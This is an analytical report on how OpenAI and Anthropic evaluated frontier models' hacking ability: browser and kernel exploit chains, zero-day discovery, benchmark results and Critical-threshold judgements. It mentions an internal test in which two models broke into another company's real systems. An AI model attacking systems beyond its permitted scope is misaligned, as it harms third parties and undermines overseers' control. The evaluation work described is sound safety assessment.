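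OpenAI counted the same test as evidence for High and against Critical. The argument against Critical is fairly strong, though limited. A primitive is not a functional exploit, and in a browser a functional exploit of critical severity usually requires an exploit chain. A model that could build such exploits in "many" hardened systems should have built at least one, given days of work and plenty of computing power. GPT-5.5 built none, which falls short under any definition of "many".

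According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 searched broadly enough but lacked judgement about which leads deserved serious work, how to turn a crash into control, and when to abandon a bug that could only cause a crash. An experienced exploit developer has that judgement. The framework's zero-day condition covers what a model can do "without human intervention", so a model can stay below Critical even if an expert could use it to complete an exploit chain. VulnLMP was not designed to measure what an expert and a model could do together.

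Outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough the test was, because OpenAI did not publish the number of projects, the computing budget, or how many leads turned out to be real vulnerabilities. A failure on three programs over two days would mean much less than a failure on thirty over a month. OpenAI also wrote that the campaigns were "supervised and redirected over time" but did not specify whether people or software did this. If people did, the failure counts for more, since the model failed even with help. OpenAI's summary excludes only "functional critical severity exploits" in standard configurations, so the model may have produced working exploits of lower severity or against unusual settings.

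OpenAI's reasoning was weaker on the second Critical condition, which concerns new attack strategies against hardened targets. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, which OpenAI attributed to persistence. OpenAI said the model still fell short of the condition because its performance elsewhere at finding and exploiting novel vulnerabilities was limited, but the condition does not require zero-days. A better reason is that the simulated networks were not hardened, so success in them could not meet the condition.

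By then, more evidence supported the High rating. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, eleven weeks after GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. Irregular judged that GPT-5.5 might remove some bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. This is almost word for word one of the two ways a model can qualify as High under the framework.

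### GPT-5.6 Sol: closer, with the same verdict

On 9 July, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) and treated all of them as High. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and "pieces of exploits" but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets.

OpenAI could no longer learn much about Sol from easier tests. Sol scored 96.7% on a new set of 63 capture-the-flag challenges, which the company had chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex seldom solved them even with a lot of computing power.

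In VulnLMP, Sol used fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than GPT-5.5 to identify promising leads and dead ends. GPT-5.5 could use one memory flaw only to crash the program, while Sol turned the same flaw into a controlled primitive. Sol still produced no full chain, and OpenAI repeated its April diagnosis about judgement almost word for word. When OpenAI previewed the model in June, it had named two of the targets, Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based. It had also limited its claim to "the conditions tested" and acknowledged that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

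VulnLMP was the only test in the July card that OpenAI assigned to the Critical threshold. OpenAI ran three others for information only, with no pass mark for either level. ExploitBench and ExploitGym start from known flaws, while SEC-Bench Pro comes closer to testing discovery. It covers 183 vulnerabilities in the engines that run web-page code in Chrome and Firefox. The model receives an old version of the engine, the relevant source files and the broad type of flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. Because these flaws are already known, even a perfect score would not show that a model can find new ones.

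OpenAI did not run a separate search of this kind with Terra or Luna. It inferred from Sol's failure that they would fail too, because both are smaller than Sol and score lower on related tests. That seems sound if Sol is the strongest of the three at this work.

Four weeks later, OpenAI updated Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. In the accompanying card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI kept both below Critical because their measured abilities resembled those of the July versions. It listed VulnLMP among its tests but gave no new VulnLMP result. OpenAI also treated the updated Luna as High, although it missed the High pass mark on CVE-Bench. In February, the company had said a model needed strong results on all three of its tests to reach High. Keeping the label on a weaker model is cautious, but it means readers cannot work out a model's rating from its scores alone.

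### What FrontierCyber adds

A drawback of VulnLMP is that OpenAI designs it, runs it and publishes only a summary. Irregular's FrontierCyber test gives outsiders actual counts. The paper *FrontierCyber* describes the problem with using ordinary zero-day hunting as evidence. The findings are real, but they depend on the choice of target, the timing, the tools and luck, and nobody can reuse a flaw as a fair test once it is public. Irregular therefore kept the real systems and held the conditions around them constant.

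Each challenge gives the model a real product, such as a phone, router or database, and a goal, such as reading the messages on the phone. It also sets a starting position, which is the access, tools, information and time the model gets. Irregular plants no flaws, and every model gets the same goal and starting position. A model proves success by retrieving a hidden value that it could obtain only by reaching the goal.

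When a challenge has no known flaw, nobody knows in advance how hard it is. Irregular estimates difficulty from factors such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code, how many exploits an attack would probably need, and how strong the defences are. It sorts the challenges into four bands, Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, and later checks its estimates against what the models did. It also looks for partial progress. For example, testers may install an app with a unique name on a phone that a model is attacking through the web browser. The browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are installed, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the goal.

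The July results were as follows.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 | 3 of 44 |
| Medium | 10 of 77 | 5 of 80 |
| Hard | 4 of 67 | 3 of 69 |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 19 of 197 | 11 of 205 |

The totals differ slightly because some devices were unavailable for some runs. Sol's overall success rate was 9.6%, compared with 5.4% for GPT-5.5. If each challenge were an independent trial, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in ten, so Irregular was right to call Sol only slightly stronger. Sol's average cost per success was also about the same as GPT-5.5's, or a little higher.

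The difficulty bands look rough, since Sol failed 39 of the 44 Easy challenges but solved a slightly larger share of the Medium ones. The Elite result is weak evidence, because a model able to solve one Elite challenge in ten would still fail all nine almost 40% of the time.

The 19 solved challenges also can't be counted as 19 zero-days, because one of them, the 55-minute case, started from a published fix, and two challenges may share a flaw. Irregular reported "multiple" new zero-days without giving a number.

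Irregular described two of the flaws in general terms. One, in a widely used open-source database, lets someone with a restricted, read-only account take full control of the database and run commands on its server. Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit it. The other affects several current phone models from a major manufacturer, even with the latest security updates. It lets a malicious app, once installed, read, change or delete other apps' files. OpenAI's summaries were milder. For the database flaw, OpenAI mentioned changes to data but not control of the server, and for the phone flaw, only the reading of private data. Irregular reported all the flaws to the companies or projects responsible. It ran the tests without the released product's cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the model can do, not what an ordinary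 user could get from it.

### GPT-5.5 had already found the worst of them

According to Irregular, GPT-5.5 also found the most severe of these vulnerabilities. Irregular therefore treated finding them as an ability the previous generation already had, not as a new threshold that Sol had crossed.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the system card covered Irregular's two older sets of challenges but had no FrontierCyber result. OpenAI published the model's FrontierCyber scores eleven weeks later, in the July card. Neither company has said when GPT-5.5 was tested, so one of them may have known the scores earlier. But Irregular insists on comparing models at the same time and on the same version of the benchmark, because the products and their defences keep changing. That suggests it tested GPT-5.5 at about the same time as Sol, when the public had already been using GPT-5.5 for weeks.

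The results probably would not have changed the April rating, since OpenAI had them in July and still rated the stronger model below Critical. In April, OpenAI had cited the model's limited performance at finding and exploiting novel vulnerabilities. Solving 11 of 205 challenges is limited performance, but each solution was a successful break-in to a current, widely used product. The tests that OpenAI reported at release did not reveal this.

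### Do the findings fit the framework's words?

By July, Sol met the High definition on the most natural reading. It had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in databases and phones, which are relevant to real attackers, and had done work that would take a specialist days. A model that fails nine times in ten can still remove a bottleneck for a criminal who will take any victim, because the criminal can run it against 200 products and use whichever attacks work. The failure rate matters more to a spy who needs to get into one particular system. OpenAI's wording became firmer accordingly. In February it could not be certain that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but in July it wrote that even Terra and Luna "do reach" the threshold.

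Whether Sol meets the Critical threshold is less clear-cut than OpenAI's summary suggests. The phrase "pieces of exploits" fits the VulnLMP results but not FrontierCyber, where the model had to complete the exploit to get the hidden value. Several parts of the zero-day condition appear to be met individually. The exploits were functional, at least some of the vulnerabilities were unknown, and the model chose its own route from a fixed starting point. A fully updated phone is also a hardened system in the ordinary sense, and the flaw broke the separation between apps, one of the phone's main protections.

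The rest of the condition is harder to meet. Both flaws that Irregular described require the attacker to already have a foothold, either an account on the database or an app on the phone. Such requirements lower a CVSS score, and neither company has published one, so there is no public evidence that Sol reached the top of the severity scale. Irregular also found that Sol had clear limitations against hardened targets. Nobody outside the companies knows how many separate systems the 19 successes cover or how well defended those were, so it is unclear whether they count as "many". The need for a foothold also counts against the condition about new strategies, because someone else would have to carry out the opening stage of the attack. "Below Critical" was therefore a defensible verdict for Sol under the threshold's wording.

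OpenAI still based this verdict on something that had not happened. In the August card, it described its evaluations as a lower bound on capability, since longer runs or a different harness might reveal more. On 21 July, twelve days after the GPT-5.6 card appeared, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had together used unknown vulnerabilities to break into another company's real systems during an internal test. OpenAI has not separated Sol's contribution from the stronger model's, so the episode does not prove the verdict wrong, but it makes it harder to treat a failure in VulnLMP as the limit of what Sol could do.

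OpenAI also applied "ruling out" differently at the two levels. It classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High after the model passed three tests that were too easy to prove it had High capability, but kept Sol below Critical after Sol failed one test that was nearly as hard as the Critical threshold itself. An early-warning test for Critical, comparable to those used for High, would have had a lower pass mark, perhaps controlled primitives in a current browser, and GPT-5.5 might have passed it in April. On 7 August, OpenAI announced for the first time that it could not rule out Critical for a model, Astra.

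## What evidence put GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's Critical level?

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical mainly because the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in an operating-system kernel and built complete exploits for both, with no expert steering the research. Benchmarks and Irregular's tests suggest that the model's ability extends well beyond those two programs. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and only OpenAI has published an account of the browser and kernel tests.

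On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and its experts' assessments, and it published no scores. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI planned to release. This wording leaves open the capability of the unreleased model that took part with Sol in July's break-in. OpenAI has since deactivated that unreleased model.

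### The browser and kernel tests

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired VulnLMP, the test on which it had based its verdicts on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also retired its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, which had become too easy. It replaced them with newer benchmarks and what it calls expert-led assessments. That name is a little misleading, because the experts could only supervise for safety and check the results. The GPT-6 Astra system card explains that a human researcher normally directs this kind of work by suggesting ideas, pointing the model to a part of the program they know well, and keeping it away from dead ends. In these tests, the rules barred the experts from sharing expert knowledge or influencing what the model investigated.

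This restriction suits the framework's phrase "without human intervention". It also tests the earlier models' main weakness, poor judgement about leads.

Astra's task was to find unknown vulnerabilities in widely used, hardened software and use them to take over each target. It received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the program, and common research tools such as debuggers. It ran in Codex, OpenAI's standard programming agent, with web access, and could delegate parts of the work to up to 64 subagents, other AI agents working in parallel.

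Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities in the browser and combined them into an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox. When the browser opened a prepared web page, the chain ran commands on the computer itself. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the copy of the browser they had supplied lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official stable release, and it did so in another 12 hours.

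Astra also found several unknown vulnerabilities in the operating system's latest source code. Within 12 hours it had a working local privilege-escalation exploit for a hardened configuration. Such an exploit gives an ordinary user with limited access complete control of the machine.

OpenAI's two accounts of the kernel exploit differ. Its 1 September announcement describes a chain that combined multiple vulnerabilities, while the card published with the model describes an exploit that used one of them. The result is the same, so the difference does not affect the rating. But outsiders cannot check which account is right, because OpenAI is withholding the products' names and the technical details until the makers have had time to fix the flaws.

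The browser result is the more important of the two for the rating. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.5 and Sol below Critical because neither produced a full exploit chain, and Astra produced one against the browser release that the public uses. Rating Astra below Critical would have required OpenAI to abandon its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI describes "several" evaluations on targets "including" a browser and a kernel, but gives results for only those two. Succeeding on two targets out of ten would be quite different from succeeding on two out of two. OpenAI also does not give the number of attempts on each target or the computing cost.

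OpenAI also did not report Sol's performance on the same task or a VulnLMP score for Astra, so no published test shows both Sol failing to build a chain and Astra succeeding. Some of the difference could come from the setup, such as the subagents or OpenAI's Ultra reasoning setting, although VulnLMP had also allowed long parallel runs. The best evidence that the model itself improved comes from tests run on both models under the same conditions.

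### What the benchmarks add

OpenAI gives little weight to Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench because the model may have learned about the vulnerabilities in the test during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 high-severity vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch. OpenAI reported that Astra achieved full code execution much more often than Sol did and used far fewer tokens.

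In the new version of the test, Astra unexpectedly found two zero-days and used them in its exploit chains. This matters more than its score. The test neither required nor asked it to search for unknown flaws, so it apparently did so as a way to complete the task, as a skilled attacker would. The test targeted a browser's code engine, which is a smaller target than a complete browser with its sandbox.

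OpenAI's other new test, Sandbox Bench, required a model to break into software resembling parts of the company's internal systems. Its 22 challenges cover three types of software: runtimes, which run other programs' code; parsers, which read particular file formats; and egress proxies, which control what a computer can send to the internet. The model received the source code and had to retrieve a hidden value to prove it had broken in.

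| Type of target | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runtimes | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| File parsers | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Egress proxies | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

All but one of the vulnerabilities in Sandbox Bench were zero-days, so it is the clearest like-for-like comparison of the two models on unknown flaws. The gap between them is so large that luck is unlikely to explain it. Astra also succeeded on ten different targets, which the browser and kernel tests could not show.

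However, these targets are less well defended than a browser or a kernel. OpenAI describes them as a first layer of protection and says its security does not depend on them, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround the runtimes. It built the test to learn where strengthening that first layer would help, and has not reported whether Astra could also have broken through the next layer.

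In all these tests the model could read the target's source code, which is unavailable for much commercial software. The SRE-Bench benchmark measures whether a model can work out what a program does from the finished program alone. It contains 262 finished programs built from 19 private originals, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Given four attempts at each challenge, Astra fully solved 99.2% of them and Sol 68.7%. The result suggests that hiding the source code would not slow Astra down much, although understanding a program is a different skill from finding a flaw in it.

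### Irregular's results

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real products, and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by how hard the company had expected each challenge to be.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
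| All | 38% | 15% |

In September, Irregular ran both models on the same snapshot of the benchmark (its state at one point in time), and Astra's success rate was about two and a half times Sol's. Sol scored higher than its 19 of 197 in July, but this does not show that Sol improved, because the July test used a different snapshot. For the same reason, comparing Astra's September score with Sol's July score would wrongly make Astra's success rate look four times as high as Sol's.

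Irregular described some of the flaws in general terms. Astra found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and built an exploit that ran code with the database server's privileges. The flaw was present in several release lines, including the newest. Astra also found that, on an up-to-date phone, an app with permission to read text messages could change or delete them. It examined the phone's software and practised on message databases of its own before altering the target message.

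OpenAI's card mentions another flaw, in a widely used cloud database, that lets someone without an account read and change any data. Unlike the two flaws Irregular described after testing Sol, an attacker can exploit this one from anywhere on the network without first gaining a foothold.

Astra also attacked the JavaScript engine of a common browser and ran its own code there. But Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox for this challenge. In an ordinary browser, an attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox. Irregular's browser result therefore does not confirm OpenAI's, because it leaves out the sandbox escape that made OpenAI's result so significant.

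Astra's improvement over Sol was uneven across Irregular's other tests. In CyScenarioBench, which tests long, multi-stage attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. In single-skill challenges on evasion, Astra did hardly any better than Sol, scoring 52% to 51%.

Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This appears to contradict OpenAI's Critical rating, which requires exploits in hardened systems.

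The two conclusions can both be true. Irregular reported results from its own tests, which ran without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 41 hours on the browser. Irregular did not publish its time limits, so it is unclear whether its hardest challenges allowed as much work. The companies may also use different standards, so that a current browser counts as "hardened" for OpenAI but not as "fully hardened" for Irregular.

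Irregular's finding is still a reason for caution about OpenAI's. Irregular was the only outside firm whose cyber results OpenAI included in the card, and in its tests Astra failed wherever the defences were complete. Seven Elite challenges are too few to prove much, as in July, but for now the claim that Astra can defeat the best-defended software depends on OpenAI's two tests.

### Do one browser and one kernel count as "many"?

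The framework's zero-day condition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. Only the browser and kernel results meet the rest of the condition, and two systems are fewer than "many" ordinarily means.

Relaxing the other requirements can raise the total. The Sandbox Bench successes add ten targets, but these had weaker defences. Irregular's 86 successes cover phones, databases and other products that matter to real users. As in July, the successes may not all be separate zero-days. By this looser count, Astra has broken into dozens of systems, but few of them are clearly hardened.

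OpenAI could also argue that browsers and kernels are among the most closely examined programs in the world, so a model that defeats one of each in under two days can probably defeat many easier targets. This is reasonable, and the framework's "holistic judgment" allows for it, but success on hard targets does not guarantee success on easier ones. Astra failed more than a third of the challenges that Irregular had labelled Easy and solved a larger share of the Hard ones than of the Medium ones, though some of the products it failed on may have had no flaw to find.

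OpenAI could have provided stronger evidence by testing more targets. The kernel took less than 12 hours and the browser 41, so there was time for several more tests in the 25 days between the first announcement and the verdict, provided the company had enough experts to supervise them. Publishing the success or failure of tests on ten hardened systems would have supported the claim about "many" systems far better than two successes from an unknown number of attempts.

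The phrase "all severity levels" is less of a problem, if it means exploits up to the top of the scale. A chain that takes over a computer when someone opens a web page belongs near the top, as does a flaw that gives people without accounts access to a cloud database. The phone flaw, which lets an attacker change text messages, is less serious. OpenAI and Irregular have not published CVSS scores for any of these, but the range looks wide enough to fit the phrase.

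The evidence also supports "without human intervention" fairly well. People intervened in the browser test once, to tell Astra that its exploit had to work on the official release. On a strict reading, this could count as feedback on a failed attempt, but it contained no technical help under the rules of the test, and Astra had already escaped the weaker version's sandbox by itself.

OpenAI's public explanations of the verdict use softer wording than the framework. Its release-day summary described Critical as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This version replaces "hardened" with "well-protected", drops the reference to severity, and allows a person to guide some steps. The evidence fits the summary better than it fits the framework. The card quotes the original wording in full, so OpenAI did not hide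 the difference, but most readers will have seen only the softer version.

A model can also reach Critical by meeting the framework's second condition, which covers new strategies for whole attacks. OpenAI has not said which condition Astra met. The browser test partly fits the second, since Astra started with a goal and ended with control of the computer. But it attacked only one program in a lab, with no network to cross and no data to steal. In September, the CyScenarioBench results were the best published evidence on longer attacks.

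The September evidence strongly supports a rating above Sol's. It proves that Astra could build the kind of exploit that Critical describes, but the number of systems it could do this for must be inferred. Under OpenAI's precautionary rule, that inference was enough to act on. The claim that Astra "meets" the Critical wording is probably right, but it goes somewhat further than the published results.

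### What outsiders have found since

Press reports from September mostly repeat OpenAI's account. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, for example, attributes the test results to the company. The makers of the browser and the operating system can judge the claims better, because OpenAI sent them the findings and Astra wrote reports and patches for the flaws. Until OpenAI names the products, nobody else can match the claims to published fixes.

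The most substantial outside test came three months after the verdict. On 1 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), specialists had reviewed the network's security design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra broke in on 11 of 12 attempts, and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt.

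This result supports OpenAI's verdict through the second condition. It also clearly separates Sol from Astra, as OpenAI's ratings do. However, the network was a simulation, and the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model, a head start. A network that nobody defends in real time is easier to attack than the "hardened targets" in the condition, at least if hardening includes people who respond to alarms. The result is also not direct evidence about browsers or kernels.

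### Later GPT-6 models

OpenAI has since placed at least three more models at Critical. The first was GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved security customers, announced on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was at High.

The figures for GPT-6 Cyber are much larger than those in the Astra card. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI said the model had reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 exploited by GPT-5.6 Sol using the same harness. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity, and showed that 30 known problems were worse than people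 had thought.

The Firefox findings are useful because the browser's maker judged their severity, so the evidence does not come from OpenAI alone. OpenAI backed each of the 81 with a reproducible test, which shows that the flaw is real but is not a working exploit. The Linux result does count exploits, but for vulnerabilities that the model had reproduced, which suggests that they were already known. Each result shows that the model can find or exploit a great many flaws in a single system, while the framework requires exploits of unknown flaws in many systems.

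On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the company's decision that both meet the Critical threshold and its description of them as its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol's rating shows how quickly the ability spread beyond the top model. It received the same cyber rating as GPT-6.2 Astra, the highest available, even though it fell short of the High level for AI self-improvement that GPT-6.2 Astra reached.

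OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) distinguishes the tests that informed the Critical assessment from those OpenAI ran for information more clearly than the GPT-6 Astra card did. Outside evidence is also stronger for GPT-6.2 Astra than it was for GPT-6 Astra at release, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. According to Thesis9, its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

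OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical, so once GPT-6 Astra had reached it, OpenAI had little left to decide in rating stronger successors. A model that has defeated one browser and one kernel gets the same rating as a later model that can defeat most of the software in use.

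## What did Anthropic's system cards report, and what led it to restrict Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic does not rate its models High or Critical, because its policy has no cyber threshold. It still withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Two months earlier, it had released Claude Opus 4.6 publicly, although that model had found more than 500 zero-days. The main difference was that Mythos Preview could reliably turn vulnerabilities into working exploits.

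### Claude Opus 4.6 and its 500 zero-days

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues published their research on Opus 4.6 on 5 February, the day Anthropic released the model. They put the model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with the latest versions of open-source projects. They gave it ordinary programming tools, debuggers, and fuzzers, which feed a program random input to make it crash, but no advice on using these tools and no harness designed for finding flaws. The model found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities. Some were decades old, and some were in projects that fuzzers had been testing for years.

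According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), people validated all these findings. The team kept this manageable by focusing on memory errors, which software can detect automatically. The model then criticised its own findings, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Anthropic's security researchers checked the first batch and wrote the fixes by hand, and outside researchers helped as the number of findings grew.

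Opus 4.6 found a previously unreported flaw (a zero-day) in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. After fuzzing and reading the code turned up nothing, it searched the project's change history, found an old security fix, and looked for other places that needed the same repair, as human researchers also do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 stated that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined no formal cyber threshold at any safety level. The "Cyber Operations" passage in the version then in force was therefore not a formal threshold; it described abilities to assess but required no particular safeguards. Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against misuse and theft, after comparing it with thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. The zero-days did not formally factor into that decision.

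Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its cyber tests, so the company could no longer use them to track progress, and that the model showed signs of abilities the company had expected to see later. During a one-week assessment of the model, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also discovered new vulnerabilities in open and closed software. Some of that work involved experts using the model, so it may not have found every vulnerability on its own. In response to these findings, Anthropic added probes, which detect misuse by measuring activity inside the model as it writes an answer, and said it might block malicious traffic in real time.

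The card describes two ways AI could cause serious cyber harm. In the first, models help unskilled groups attack poorly defended targets, or help elite groups run more attacks at once. In the second, models that find highly novel vulnerabilities and build exploits allow a state with few resources to operate like the best government hacking teams. Because there was no threshold, no level of capability in either case would have required Anthropic to hold a model back.

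### Firefox and the gap between finding and exploiting

In March, Anthropic reported on a harder trial, in which Opus 4.6 searched the current version of the Firefox browser. The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. Over two weeks, it scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla. Every report described a real bug, but only 22 of the bugs were vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

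Anthropic then asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the vulnerabilities it had found. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the target computer, as an attacker would. It did this only twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits were crude and worked only because the test left out some of the browser's defences, most importantly its sandbox.

Anthropic concluded that defenders had the advantage for the moment, because the model was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It doubted that the advantage would last. Anthropic wrote that it would "need to consider additional safeguards or other actions" if a future model broke through the "exploitation barrier".

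This sentence in a blog post was the closest thing Anthropic had to a cyber threshold. It concerned exploitation because the company had already accepted that its public model could find zero-days at scale. It specified no test and committed Anthropic only to consider acting. It may also have been less of a forecast than it seems, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. The company has not said when it first recognised how well the model could write exploits.

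### How Anthropic tested Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives fairly little space to benchmarks in its cyber section. The model reproduced 83% of the 1,507 known flaws in the CyberGym test, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it now preferred to judge models by their work on real software, and it left most of the detail to the post by Carlini and colleagues.

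Anthropic's researchers placed a program and its source code in a container, an environment isolated from the internet and other systems. They started the model in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, formed ideas about what might be wrong, and ran the program to test them. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with steps to reproduce it.

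The researchers ran many copies of the model, each starting from a different file, to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. The model had first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the search began with the highest-rated files, such as those that handle data from the internet. A final copy of the model read each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and important enough to pursue.

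As with Opus 4.6, the team concentrated on memory errors. Critical software is often written in programming languages that permit these errors, and experts have already removed the easy ones, so finding the rest is a good test of skill. A checking tool can also distinguish real memory errors from false reports almost perfectly. This focus makes the findings more reliable but limits what they cover. Mythos Preview also found many logic flaws, in which a program does something its designers never intended without accessing forbidden memory, such as letting someone log in without a password. The researchers had no comparable automatic check for those flaws.

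Finding flaws this way is cheap. About a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the larger figure is a fairer measure of the cost.

Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws without expert guidance. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening to find a flaw that would let them run code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. With no human help after the initial request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of certain servers. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the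 same flaw, but only with human guidance.

### What it found and exploited

Mythos Preview outperformed Opus 4.6 by a much larger margin at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The comparison below includes a test that Anthropic regularly runs on about a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic grades the worst crash a model can cause on a five-tier scale, where tier 5 is complete control over what the program does next.

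| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws reproduced (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Open-source projects, tiers 1 and 2 | 150–175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 595 crashes in total |
| Open-source projects, tier 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits for Firefox's code engine | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |

The ten tier 5 results were on separate, fully patched targets, which makes them stronger evidence than the Firefox figure. The Firefox test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found and Mozilla had since fixed, and it again left out the sandbox. The card describes 250 attempts, so 181 successes would be about 72%. But almost every success used the same two bugs, so the model had not built 181 different exploits. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. It used four distinct bugs in all,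 compared with one for Opus 4.6.

The model also exploited known flaws in Linux. The researchers gave it 100 flaws, it picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to gain full control of the machine succeeded. In a few cases, the model referred to exploits that others had already published, so this result partly reflects memory.

The claim that Mythos Preview exploited zero-days in "every major operating system and every major web browser" is broader than the detailed account, which covers Linux, FreeBSD and "most other major operating systems". In several browsers, the model found the flaws and combined them into a partial exploit by itself, but the researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe. One result was a web page that broke out of the sandbox and gave an attacker access to the core of the operating system.

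By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview attacked a wider range of systems than GPT-6 Astra did five months later, so it better fits the word "many" in OpenAI's Critical threshold. It fits the threshold's phrase "without human intervention" less clearly, at least for the full browser attacks. Anthropic never had to decide whether its model met such a definition.

According to the card, external testers found that an early version of the model "failed to find any novel exploits" in a correctly configured, up-to-date sandbox. It also failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control network, although it was the first model to complete one on a company network, which would take an expert more than ten hours. Performance was still improving when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the failures show only what it could do within that limit.

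### How people checked the reports

In February, people had validated all 500 findings, but by April Mythos Preview had reported far too many for people to check them all. Carlini and colleagues wrote that it had identified thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, but this number was based largely on the model's own ratings. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level of it in 98%. The researchers said that if this held for the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws.

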